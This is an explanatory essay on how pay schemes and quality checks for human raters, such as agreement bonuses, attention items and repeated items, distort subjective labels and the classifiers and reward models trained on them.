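The bigger difficulty is knowing which groups to use. If the company records age and gender but not religion, the dissenter's answers will still look like mistakes. Ivey and colleagues suggest that software could instead group raters by how they answer, though they didn't test this. Orlikowski and colleagues found that much stable disagreement is personal, so some careful raters will dissent from any group they are put in. On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted groups' politeness ratings better than models trained on ordinary aggregates, but the difference was not significant for offensiveness.

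### Asking the same rater twice

A check that compares a rater only with herself doesn't need to know her group. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied this for raters who choose the better of two AI answers. The company slips some items in twice and counts how often the rater gives the same answer both times. Their model assumes that she considers an item carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise tosses a coin:

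repeat rate = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ (delta) allows for honest wavering, because a careful rater still changes her answer with probability δ/2. The dissenter repeats her answer 95 per cent of the time. If careful raters never wavered, this rate would mean she had considered 90 per cent of the jokes carefully.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same items. Liu and colleagues calculated how many items this would take on four real datasets, assuming the best case, where the checker knows exactly how the population would divide on each item. On three datasets, it took 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them each week. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its choices were clear.

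Expert checks are slow on divisive items because careful raters match the expert only slightly more often than random ones do. If opinion splits 70 to 30, a careful rater matches a careful expert from the same population 58 per cent of the time, and a rater who flips a coin does so 50 per cent of the time, a gap of eight points. If raters instead answer the same item twice, a careful rater who never wavers matches her first answer every time, and the gap is 50 points. The number of items needed rises with the inverse square of the gap, so the expert check needs about 39 times as many items as the repeat check.

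Real raters waver a lot, though. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main simulation of bonus schemes, which means that careful raters contradict themselves on 1 per cent of items. *Consistency is Key* found that raters contradicted themselves on about 26 per cent when they saw offensive texts again two weeks later. At that rate, repeats still need only about a ninth as many items as an expert check, but a high pass mark would exclude many honest raters. Suppose a company repeats 20 jokes and requires 17 matches. The dissenter would pass 98 per cent of the time and a coin-tosser about once in 800 attempts, but an honest rater who wavers as much as those in *Consistency is Key* would pass only 21 per cent of the time. The check would wrongly exclude people who find the jokes difficult to judge, while those with rigid opinions would pass. Repeating items within a session would reduce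 the wavering, partly because raters would remember what they had clicked.

Repeats also fail completely against the clicker, who matches on every one. Liu and colleagues treat carelessness as coin-tossing, whereas the spammers who stood out in DICES-350 were the uniform ones. Their bonus schemes would make this worse, because if pay rises with the repeat rate, always pressing the same button earns the maximum. (The stability weights proposed for Community Notes have a similar weakness.)

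Correcting for chance, as kappa does, would fix part of this. The dissenter says yes to 60 per cent of jokes, so she would repeat herself 52 per cent of the time by chance, and her corrected score is (95 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.90. Someone who clicks "no" on 98 jokes out of 100, and "yes" on two by accident, would repeat about 96 per cent of their answers by chance and score roughly zero. But a careful rater who finds only two jokes in 100 offensive might not be shown either of them again, and would then look the same as the clicker.

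### Attention items, timing and written reasons

Attention items ask for a particular answer, such as "select yes here", to test whether someone is reading. They don't depend on anyone's opinion, but *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) notes that raters can easily tell them from the real task, so they can pass them and still do the task badly. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* found that most bogus respondents passed both an attention check and a check for speeding.

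Using ordinary items with an obvious answer makes the checks harder to spot. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) gave each rater two explicit instructions and two ordinary posts on which all earlier raters from every country had agreed, and kept only the labels of people who passed all four checks. This again makes agreement a condition for having one's labels kept. If a post offends one person in ten, there is still about a one-in-five chance that 15 earlier raters would all call it harmless. Using that post as a check would then exclude every later rater who is honestly offended by it.

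Attention items also exclude some groups more than others. The best evidence comes from *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024), because it used a panel recruited at random from the German population, not volunteers from a commercial site. The text above a question about leaving the European Union told 4,026 people to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. When the instruction stood alone, 79 per cent clicked the logo, compared with 41 per cent when it came near the end of a four-paragraph text.

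The share who passed, worked out from the make-up of the sample before and after removing those who failed, differed between groups:

| Group | Passed |
|---|---|
| Lowest education | 52% |
| Highest education | 66% |
| Youngest (under 29) | 54% |
| Aged 49 to 58 | 64% |
| Men | 57% |
| Women | 65% |

Removing everyone who failed would have cut the share of people with the lowest education from 15.5 to 13.2 per cent. That loss is modest, but it would grow if a requester required people to pass several such checks. Some people who fail may have read the instruction, since Rettig and Blom cite research in which a small share of respondents deliberately ignored it. Rettig and Blom didn't compare people by first language, but an instruction buried in 347 words is presumably harder to find for someone reading in a second language.

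Evidence on ethnicity is more limited. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, American students who identified as Black were more likely to fail at least one check, while age and gender made no significant difference. Only 55 of the 407 students failed any, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Sometimes people fail an attention check because of its layout. YouGov found that removing a line break from a check significantly improved pass rates among people on small screens, and phone users are more often young, poor or less educated. Rettig and Blom, however, found that smartphone users were more likely to pass their check. A requester therefore can't assume that a check that worked well elsewhere will be fair on their own page.

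Time limits have a different bias. Rettig and Blom compared their check with a common rule that treats anyone who takes less than 0.3 seconds per word as inattentive. The rule wrongly flagged 10 per cent of all respondents, who had answered quickly but followed the hidden instruction. Of these fast readers, 44 per cent had the highest level of education, compared with 33 per cent of the whole sample. The rule also missed 7 per cent who failed the check but took long enough, and people with little education were over-represented in this group. A time limit can therefore leave a sample that looks balanced by education even though it has removed attentive people and kept inattentive ones, and careless respondents can easily pass it by waiting.

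Requesters who set a minimum response time often filter for agreement anyway. For *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a collection of news headlines labelled for emotion, researchers discarded first-round labels that took less than ten seconds, although the average was only 15 seconds. They then looked for unreliable raters by measuring how often each rater agreed with the majority.

Asking raters to explain their choices comes closest to testing whether they thought about the item. Zhang and colleagues asked for a reason on 28 per cent of their raters' choices between AI answers. They removed raters who copied and pasted reasons, apparently used AI to write them, or repeatedly gave poor ones. Across the project, they removed more than 350 raters for failing several quality or performance checks. A dissenter can pass a written-reason check by explaining her choice. But writing reasons takes time,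 the check favours people who write easily, and reviewers may mistake a view they dislike for a poor reason.

A rater who uses a language model to do the labelling may pass all of these checks if they wait a plausible time before submitting. Agreement filters don't solve this either, since a model that tends to give the common answer would score well on them.

### Telling the two raters apart

Each check catches something different, so a requester can combine several and allow a rater to fail one. In *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), researchers collecting offensiveness ratings of tweets put five checks in each batch of 40 questions: one attention item, two repeated questions, and two tweets they had already judged clearly harmless or highly offensive. They dropped a batch if the rater failed two or more checks, which removed 12 per cent of the data.

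If the answers were yes or no, this rule would handle the two raters much better than the agreement filters did. The clicker would pass both repeats and the harmless tweet but fail the highly offensive one. If the attention item asked for a yes, the clicker would fail that too, and the rule would drop the batch. The dissenter would pass unless she contradicted herself on both repeats, which would happen in about one batch in 400. If she disputed one of the two clear tweets, she would lose about one batch in ten, while someone clicking at random would lose four in five.

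The clicker might still be an honest person whom no joke offends. The company can find out by repeating some jokes with the question reversed, as "Is this joke acceptable?" A person who is never offended would switch to yes, while someone who clicks without reading would keep answering no, contradicting their earlier answers. A careful rater who misses the change in wording would fail too, so the new question should stand out.

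The dissenter's 95 per cent repeat rate shows that her answers depend on the jokes, but she may not be judging whether they are offensive. A rater who said yes to every joke longer than two lines would repeat herself just as reliably. The company could ask her to explain a few of the 60 answers where she differs from everyone else and a few where she agrees, so that she can't tell which answers are in doubt. The reviewer should check only whether each reason refers to the joke and answers the question. Her labels should stay if she writes that the jokes mock people for how they pray. If she writes instead that they aren't funny, she has been answering a different question, and the company can explain the task and ask her to label the jokes again.

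## What does a model learn from labels collected under each reward?

Suppose 100 raters label the joke, and 30 of them find it offensive. If everyone reads it carefully and reports what they think, 30 per cent of the labels are "yes". If the company pays a bonus for agreement and half of the 30 answer "no" to match the majority, 15 per cent are "yes". If it pays by the label and 20 of the 100 raters click "no" without reading, 30 per cent of the 80 careful raters still answer "yes", which makes 24 per cent of all labels. If those 20 click at random instead, they add about ten "yes" answers and raise the share to about 34 per cent.

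| | All honest | Half of the minority conform | 20% always click "no" | 20% click at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yes labels | 30% | 15% | 24% | 34% |
| Majority of all 100 raters | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| Similar jokes that a majority of five raters would call offensive | 16% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

A model trained on the majority vote of all 100 raters would learn the same thing from each dataset. But many datasets have only about five raters per item, so the majority depends partly on which raters are chosen. Across a large batch of jokes like this one, five honest raters would produce an "offensive" majority on about one joke in six. With conformity, the rate falls to about one in 38.

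A developer can also train on the individual labels. The usual penalty for wrong predictions, called log loss, is lowest on average when the model's predicted probability equals the share of yes answers in the data. The model would therefore learn to predict 30 per cent from the honest labels, and 15, 24 or 34 per cent from the others.

### What the company can correct

The company can estimate carelessness from inside the data. Suppose it mixes in some jokes that every careful rater would call offensive and some that every careful rater would call harmless. If 20 per cent of raters always click "no", 80 per cent of the labels on the clearly offensive jokes are yes, and none on the harmless ones. If they click at random, the figures are 90 and 10 per cent. Either way, the honest share on the disputed joke is

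(yes on the disputed joke − yes on harmless jokes) / (yes on offensive jokes − yes on harmless jokes)

This gives (24 − 0) / (80 − 0) in one case and (34 − 10) / (90 − 10) in the other, and both equal 30 per cent. The company doesn't need to know which raters were careless.

The correction is accurate only if careful raters are unanimous on the clear jokes and careless raters treat those jokes like any others. Careless raters must also be no more or less likely than other raters to belong to the minority. The formula would also fail to detect raters who submit a language model's answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, whose title refers to checks of this kind, treats effort as something a company cannot observe and has to estimate. Liu and colleagues estimate it from repeated items.

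Raters who conform pass all these checks. They say yes to the clearly offensive jokes because everyone else does, and they can give the same conforming answer when they see the disputed joke a second time. The formula gives (15 − 0) / (100 − 0), so the estimate stays at 15 per cent. High agreement doesn't reveal conformity either, because it has other causes. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can raise agreement.

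To measure conformity, the company needs a comparison group whose pay doesn't depend on agreement. It could randomly assign half the raters to flat pay and give both halves the same jokes. If 30 per cent of the flat-pay group says yes and 15 per cent of the bonus group does, conformity is the likely reason for the gap, once the company has corrected both figures for carelessness. But with 100 raters in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 11 percentage points, so the company would need to pool many jokes for a precise estimate. It also can't safely apply the result to other kinds of joke, because the temptation to conform depends on how outnumbered a rater expects to be. For the jokes that both groups labelled, it might as well use the flat-pay answers.

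Neither correction shows which raters held which view. After correcting for conformity, the company knows that about 15 of the 85 people who said no really found the joke offensive, but it can't tell which 15. It may be able to identify most of the careless raters by their failed checks, but it never learned what they thought of the joke. A corrected percentage is enough for a model that predicts how opinion divides, but a model that predicts each rater's answers still has to learn from the original labels.

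### Whose labels the majority vote matches

Aggregation can favour some people even when everyone has answered honestly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each rater's labels with the majority vote on eight tasks from three datasets. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, as did more than 450 of 1,481 raters when judging whether a text was positive or negative. These figures probably overstate agreement, because each rater's own label counted towards the majority and the sentiment texts had only about four labels each.

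Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared groups on the sentiment task. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black raters had 0.37. The differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The reported p-value of 0.03 may also overstate the evidence for the gap, because the test appears to have counted about 2,390 people in a dataset with 1,481 raters. A requester can therefore expect majority voting to misrepresent many individuals, and some groups slightly more than others.

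### Choosing the jury

A developer with rater-level labels can decide whose answers should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that makes this choice explicit. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The system learns to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. A moderator sets the makeup of a 12-seat jury by characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The software repeatedly draws juries of raters who fit, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

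Eighteen moderators from platforms such as Discord and Reddit took part in a test, and Gordon and colleagues analysed juries from 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data, and they changed 14 per cent of classifications. The choice of jurors may not explain all of that change, because the researchers compared the juries with a standard classifier, which differs in how it makes predictions as well as in whom it represents. Running their own system with a jury that matched the original pool would have separated the two effects.

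The jury model predicted individual raters' labels much better than the standard classifier did. On the five-point scale, its average error was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the classifier. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given raters' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

A jury can't restore opinions that raters never reported. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of a religious community and 20 per cent of everyone else found the joke offensive. Six community members on a jury of 12 would be enough, on average, for a majority to call it offensive. But if a match bonus had led half of the offended members to answer that it wasn't, the model would predict that only 45 per cent of the community would object. Even a jury made up entirely of community members would then lean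 towards "not offensive".

### Predicting people who disagree

Since jury learning was introduced, researchers have compared several ways of training models on disagreement. A model can predict the distribution of answers to an item, such as 30 per cent yes. It can predict each rater's answer from that person's earlier labels. Or it can predict how members of a group would answer from a description of the group.

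*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested the first two approaches on four datasets. The three best systems overall predicted individual answers and combined them into a distribution. But individual answers were hard to predict when there were many raters. On 18,778 social media exchanges that 506 people had labelled for irony, always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6 per cent of the time. The winning system was wrong 28.9 per cent of the time, and no other system did significantly better than this baseline.

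Results were much better on two datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item. In one, the raters judged whether two questions meant the same thing, and the best system's average error was 8 per cent of the scale, compared with 36 per cent for the simple guess. The leading systems on these two datasets also used the raters' written explanations, which requesters rarely collect.

The winning system relied mainly on examples of each rater's earlier answers, and adding demographics barely helped. Another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. Every rater in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues could not show how well any system would predict a new rater's answers.

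Although their models failed to generalise to new raters, Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving a model the raters' identities helped most on texts the raters disagreed about. In four of their five tasks, all but offensiveness, the model with identities predicted the spread of answers almost as well on disputed texts as on undisputed ones.

The broadest test so far suggests that models still predict dissenting raters' labels less accurately. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets and measured how often each rater disagreed with the others. Squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. On a 100-point rating, that could raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25. The number of labels a rater had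 contributed made no significant difference.

Lowmanstone and colleagues show that training on individual labels isn't enough to make a model equally accurate for every rater. But some of the raters who disagreed most were probably careless, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. The study relied on the original researchers to remove invalid labels, so its result doesn't show how well models predict a dissenter who answers consistently.

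They also suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should focus on guidelines that increase agreement, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. But if the guidelines raise agreement by imposing one standard of offence, the model becomes more accurate only because it has fewer opinions to learn.

A match bonus would have the same effect. A model that always predicts "no" for the joke matches 70 per cent of honest labels. If half of the minority conforms, it matches 85 per cent. A developer who tests the model on labels collected under the same bonus would see accuracy rise by 15 points, although the model's predictions had not changed and the labels had become less honest.

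### Choosing raters for language models

Developers of AI assistants commonly ask raters which of two answers is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. (This "reward" goes to the assistant during training and has nothing to do with raters' pay.)

Some early projects selected raters partly by agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared their choices with its researchers' own. It used a "soft cutoff" of 75 per cent agreement on both tasks, but it also asked candidates which cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about, in order to cover a broad range. Suppose a candidate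 agrees with the researchers on 95 per cent of ordinary items but never on the divisive ones. She would score about 86 per cent if one item in ten were divisive and 67 per cent if three in ten were, so the choice of test items could decide whether she was hired.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that about 40 contractors did the labelling. Just over half were in South-East Asia and 17 per cent were in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had a university degree. OpenAI published no comparable information for GPT-4.

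Selecting raters for agreement doesn't necessarily improve the result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, and leaving out those with poorer agreement did not help. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that Anthropic instead selected raters for their writing and saw agreement of 63 per cent.

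### What one reward model does with opposed preferences

A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people with different preferences supply the training data, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters compare every pair equally often, this means ranking answers by how often each one beats the others.

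The reward model can score another answer above the majority's favourite. Suppose a user asks for a joke about religion, and the four possible answers are a harsh joke, a gentle joke and two dull ones. Seventy per cent of raters rank the harsh joke first, then the gentle one, then the dull ones. The other 30 per cent put the harsh joke last and otherwise agree. The harsh joke wins 70 per cent of its comparisons. The gentle joke wins 30 per cent of its comparisons with the harsh one and all of its comparisons with the dull ones, for an average of 77 per cent. The reward model therefore gives the gentle joke the highest score, although most raters prefer the harsh one.

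How the company pays its raters can change that outcome. If a match bonus leads half of the minority to report the majority's ranking, the harsh joke wins 85 per cent of its comparisons and the gentle joke 72 per cent, so the assistant learns to tell the harsh joke. If 20 per cent of raters click at random instead, both percentages move towards 50, to 66 for the harsh joke and 71 for the gentle one. The reward model becomes less certain but still scores the gentle joke higher.

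Developers could train a separate reward model for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that such models matched their groups' preferences better, though it describes the work as preliminary. Developers could also combine the groups' scores in a way that protects the least satisfied group. Suppose the majority gives the harsh joke 9 out of 10 and the minority gives it 1, while both give the gentle joke 6. The harsh joke has the higher average (6.6 against 6), but the gentle one is much better for the minority. *APPA* (2026) adjusts each group's weight during training to balance a high average score with protecting the least satisfied group.

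Researchers have mostly developed such methods without considering how raters were paid. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for example, simulates 60 raters in three groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. The simulation deliberately excludes labelling noise, so it can't show whether keeping the groups separate still helps when some members conform or click carelessly. Methods that aim to reproduce the full spread of opinion are even rarer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure how far language models' answers differ from people's, but few train a model to match the distribution of human values.

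### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to have trained models on the same items labelled under both rewards. The closest experiment kept the raters and their answers the same and changed only how it handled disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers on gender-related subjects. They used the toxicity ratings to train seven small language models in five ways. Another AI model scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1.

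| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. Averaging, like majority voting, hides who disagreed, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. Each answer had only about three raters, who chose from five options, so there was often no majority and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. The benefit of averaging or keeping every rating could come mostly from using all the ratings to reduce noise.

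The model trained on full-consensus labels did worst, but it also had much less data. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the 1,761 answers, so it probably learned from around 260. Lower toxicity is also not the same as representing the minority, since a model could become less toxic by learning what most people dislike.

The researchers also trained models on the ratings of particular groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or White raters' feedback scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black raters' feedback, respectively. These differences are small but show that a group's judgements can affect a model's behaviour. They don't show that one group's model is better, because the scores depend on the AI scorer's standard of emotional awareness. Conservative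 and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so they may have a different standard.

The researchers had already removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating on every question. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about careless labels, and it can't measure conformity because it did not vary the pay. A direct test would randomly assign raters to a match bonus or flat pay, train a model on each group's labels, and compare both models with the opinions of people who were in neither group.

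### When a system needs one answer

A defender of consensus can reply that many systems have to make a decision. A filter either shows the joke or hides it, and knowing that 30 per cent of people object doesn't settle which it should do. Gordon and colleagues accept that any such classifier must represent some people's views more than others'. Following the majority is defensible and easier to explain to users than a moderator's choice of jury.

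But the company can apply that rule after collecting honest labels. It can also set a different threshold for each use, such as hiding a joke from a children's site if 20 per cent of people object. With honest labels, this joke would be hidden. With labels collected under the match bonus, it would not, because the share of objections would be only 15 per cent. So even a company that needs one decision has a reason to avoid paying for agreement, unless it is certain it will only ever want the majority's answer.

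Noisy labels are a more serious problem for the case against consensus, because they could harm the groups that a diverse dataset is meant to represent. Suppose the company hides any post that more than 10 per cent of a small community finds offensive, and only 2 per cent of the community objects to an ordinary post about its own religious customs. If a fifth of the community's labels are random clicks, nearly 12 per cent of its labels will mark the post as offensive, and the filter will start hiding the community's own posts. Giving the community's labels extra weight would not help, because the random clicks would gain weight too.

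This harm follows from the arithmetic, but how often it happens is unknown. Small groups are more exposed because a few careless members can change the group's recorded opinion. If a dataset includes only ten members of the community and nine find the joke offensive, but four of those nine click "no" without reading, the group's labels split five to five. In a group of 1,000 with the same proportion offended, about 400 would have to click carelessly to produce an even split.

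## How should a dataset of diverse viewpoints pay and check its raters?

To learn what a small religious community thinks of the joke, a company needs honest, careful answers from enough of the community's members. Researchers have built three public datasets with similar aims, and their papers describe very different ways of recruiting, paying and checking raters.

### PRISM, DICES and Community Alignment

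In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to talk to AI models, often about their values or something controversial in their community, and to rate the replies on a slider. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people judge the safety of a chatbot's replies to users who were trying to provoke it. The DICES column below covers DICES-350, the part of the dataset in which everyone rated the same conversations. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four AI answers.

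| | PRISM | DICES-350 | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, from Prolific | 123, from outside vendors | 3,603, from a labelling platform |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth; nearly half of raters recruited in the UK and US | US | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Group targets | Census quotas in the UK and US; at most 100 places in any other country | Equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity | A subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
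| Pay | £9 an hour | Amount not reported | $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education |
| Work per person | Six conversations | All 350 conversations | Median of 26 conversations |
| Checks | Warnings against AI-written text; inspection of 100 texts | Speed and uniform answers | Training, attention tests, audits of written reasons |
| Raters removed | None reported | 19 | More than 350 |
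| Rater-level labels released | Yes | Yes, including those of the 19 | Yes |

The DICES paper states in a checklist that it reports the hourly wage, but the section it cites gives no figure. The consent form describes the payment as an "incentive", not compensation. At the median of two minutes per conversation, the whole task would take nearly 12 hours. Without knowing the pay, readers can't judge whether the 19 people were habitually careless or had rushed through badly paid work.

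Later work has used these collections in ways that aggregate labels would not have allowed. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, used PRISM's individual profiles and ratings to study AI models tuned to particular users. The newer *PLURAL* has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. It reports that Community Alignment has 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, even counting only prompts that raters wrote themselves.

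Paying and checking raters well achieves little if the options they see are all alike, because a traditional rater who sees four secular answers can only choose the one she dislikes least. Zhang and colleagues found that when AI models generated four answers in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised that to 60 per cent.

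### Paying for time and limiting each person's share

PRISM and Community Alignment paid raters for their time rather than for matching other raters. PRISM's estimated bill was £14,850, or about £9.90 per person and 22p per rated reply. *CrowdWorkSheets* describes a fixed fee of $6.25 for 40 tweets, a task designed to take no more than 15 minutes. The researchers set the fee at a rate of $25 an hour partly so that raters would feel less pressure to rush.

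An hourly wage can easily end up rewarding agreement. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), researchers hired eight people for 17 hours a week over ten weeks, at $15 an hour. After a few weeks, they raised one group's pay to $18 because that group worked quickly and had good agreement scores. If raters in the other group knew the reason for the raise, they had a financial incentive to agree more.

PRISM and DICES-350 limited each person's influence by giving everyone about the same amount of work. Community Alignment's description of its collection procedure includes no upper limit on comparisons per rater, but raters made about 65 comparisons on average, with a median of 67. A few very heavy contributors would normally pull the average well above the median, so a small group probably didn't dominate the data.

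A low limit on labels per rater also has drawbacks. The median PRISM rater made only 19 comparisons, too few to show whether someone's unusual preferences are stable. A limit of about 200 labels would leave room for repeated items and still prevent one person from supplying thousands. But it would require recruiting more people, and later recruits may be less careful. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), people who joined later were less likely to pass the quality checks during training.

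### Setting quotas

Suppose the religious community makes up 15 per cent of the population, and the company wants 90 raters from that community. It would have to recruit about 600 people at random to get them. With quotas of 90 members and 90 others, it would need only 180 people.

The company then has to weight the results. If 90 per cent of the community and 20 per cent of everyone else find the joke offensive, 55 per cent of the 180 labels will be yes. Weighting the two groups by their share of the population lowers this to 30.5 per cent. A developer who trained on the unweighted labels would overestimate how many people object.

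An overall average rating is a poor test of whom to recruit, as an experiment with PRISM's ratings shows. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of 100 Americans choosing one AI model for everybody. Models chosen by all-white groups tended to get slightly higher average ratings from the population than models chosen by representative groups, but non-white people were worse off with them.

Researchers can only fill quotas with people the platform can reach. All 6,584 of Prolific's eligible raters in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94 per cent of PRISM's Middle Eastern raters came from Israel. Small samples also have too few people to fill quotas that combine several characteristics. Kirk and colleagues point out that a census-matched sample of 300 would include an average of 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24.

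Quality checks can leave a dataset short of its quotas after recruitment. The DICES-350 figures from before and after the removals show that Aroyo and colleagues removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. The men may have been less careful, and with numbers this small some of the gap could be chance. Either way, a company should count only raters who have passed its checks towards each quota, and keep recruiting until the quota is full.

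### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose the company wants to know whether two groups really differ on one joke, and the true figures are 70 and 50 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one. The number of raters it needs in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

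Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. The result is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90.

At the *CrowdWorkSheets* rate, a label costs 15.6 cents, so $10,000 buys 64,000 labels before platform fees.

| Purpose | Labels per joke | Jokes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five raters | 5 | 12,800 |
| Detect 70% against 50% between two groups | 180 | 355 |
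| Detect the same gap between any two of four groups | 360 | 177 |
| Detect 60% against 50% between two groups | 770 | 83 |

Even 355 jokes is optimistic, because about 18 of them would show a "significant" difference by chance if the groups didn't differ on any. Limiting the chance of any false alarm across the whole set to 5 per cent would take about 225 raters per group, which would leave enough money for only about 140 jokes.

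Pooling similar items greatly reduces the number of labels the company has to buy. Suppose it asks about 20 jokes that mock the same religion, and the gap between groups is 20 points on each. It can compare the groups' average answers across all 20. Answers from the same person are correlated, because someone who objects to one of these jokes is more likely to object to the next. If the correlation between two such answers is 0.2, the company needs 4.8 times as many labels (1 + 19 × 0.2) as it would if every label came from a different person. That is about 430 labels per group, which 22 people can supply by rating all 20 jokes. Testing each joke separately would take 1,800 labels per group.

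The ethnic groups in DICES-350 had about 22 raters each, apart from the smaller multiracial group. Comparing two groups of 22 on a single conversation would reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 50 per cent against 86 per cent. The dataset is better suited to finding patterns across types of conversation.

Pooling works only if the groups differ in the same direction on most of the items. Differences in opposite directions cancel out, as they partly would across Sap and colleagues' 15 posts. If only one joke in ten divides the groups, the average gap shrinks from 20 points to two, and detecting it takes about a hundred times as many labels. The company should therefore decide which jokes to pool before it looks at the answers.

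Another way to save money is to add raters only where they are needed. *What's Mine becomes Yours* tested a rule that started with three raters per item and added more while they disagreed too much. Starting with only three can miss minority views. If 30 per cent of raters find a joke offensive, there is a 34 per cent chance that none of the first three will, and the rule would then add no more raters.

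A safer version would start by having ten people from each group label each joke. For $10,000, the company could do this for 1,000 jokes and then buy 180 new labels for each of the 244 that looked most divisive. It should test for differences using only the new labels, because some jokes will have looked divisive by chance.

### A bonus for reading, and none for the opinion

Many labelling tasks ask one question that has a correct answer and another that doesn't, such as which religion a joke mentions and whether the joke is offensive. The company can pay a bonus for correct answers to the first and the same fee for every answer to the second.

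In a batch of 40 jokes, a project might ask ten factual questions about the jokes, with four options each, and pay raters an extra dollar for at least eight correct answers. Someone who guesses would earn the bonus about once in 2,400 batches. A careful reader who gets 95 per cent of such questions right would earn it 99 per cent of the time, whatever she thinks of the jokes. Each factual question should come after the rater has judged the joke, so that it doesn't draw her attention to one feature of it.

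This split rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Bonuses helped Ho and colleagues' proofreaders find more mistakes, so a bonus could plausibly get raters to read the jokes. But a rater could answer the factual question properly and then click anything for the judgement, or use a language model to answer both. Factual questions may also disadvantage people reading in a second language, so the company should test the questions on each group first.

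The company also has to keep opinions out of the factual part. "Does the joke insult believers?" sounds like a comprehension question but requires much the same judgement as "Is it offensive?" Expert answers can cause the same problem. On 30 per cent of conversations in DICES-350, the experts' safety label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority label was "safe". The reverse happened on 4 per cent. Paying raters to match the expert labels would have rewarded them for adopting a stricter standard.

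### Paying for reasons

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, compared 101 papers on subjective labelling with methods that social scientists use to interpret interviews and other texts. They recommend rewarding raters for engaging deeply with the material, asking them to explain their labels, and letting them add labels of their own. Theirs is a position paper and does not test how much these practices improve a dataset.

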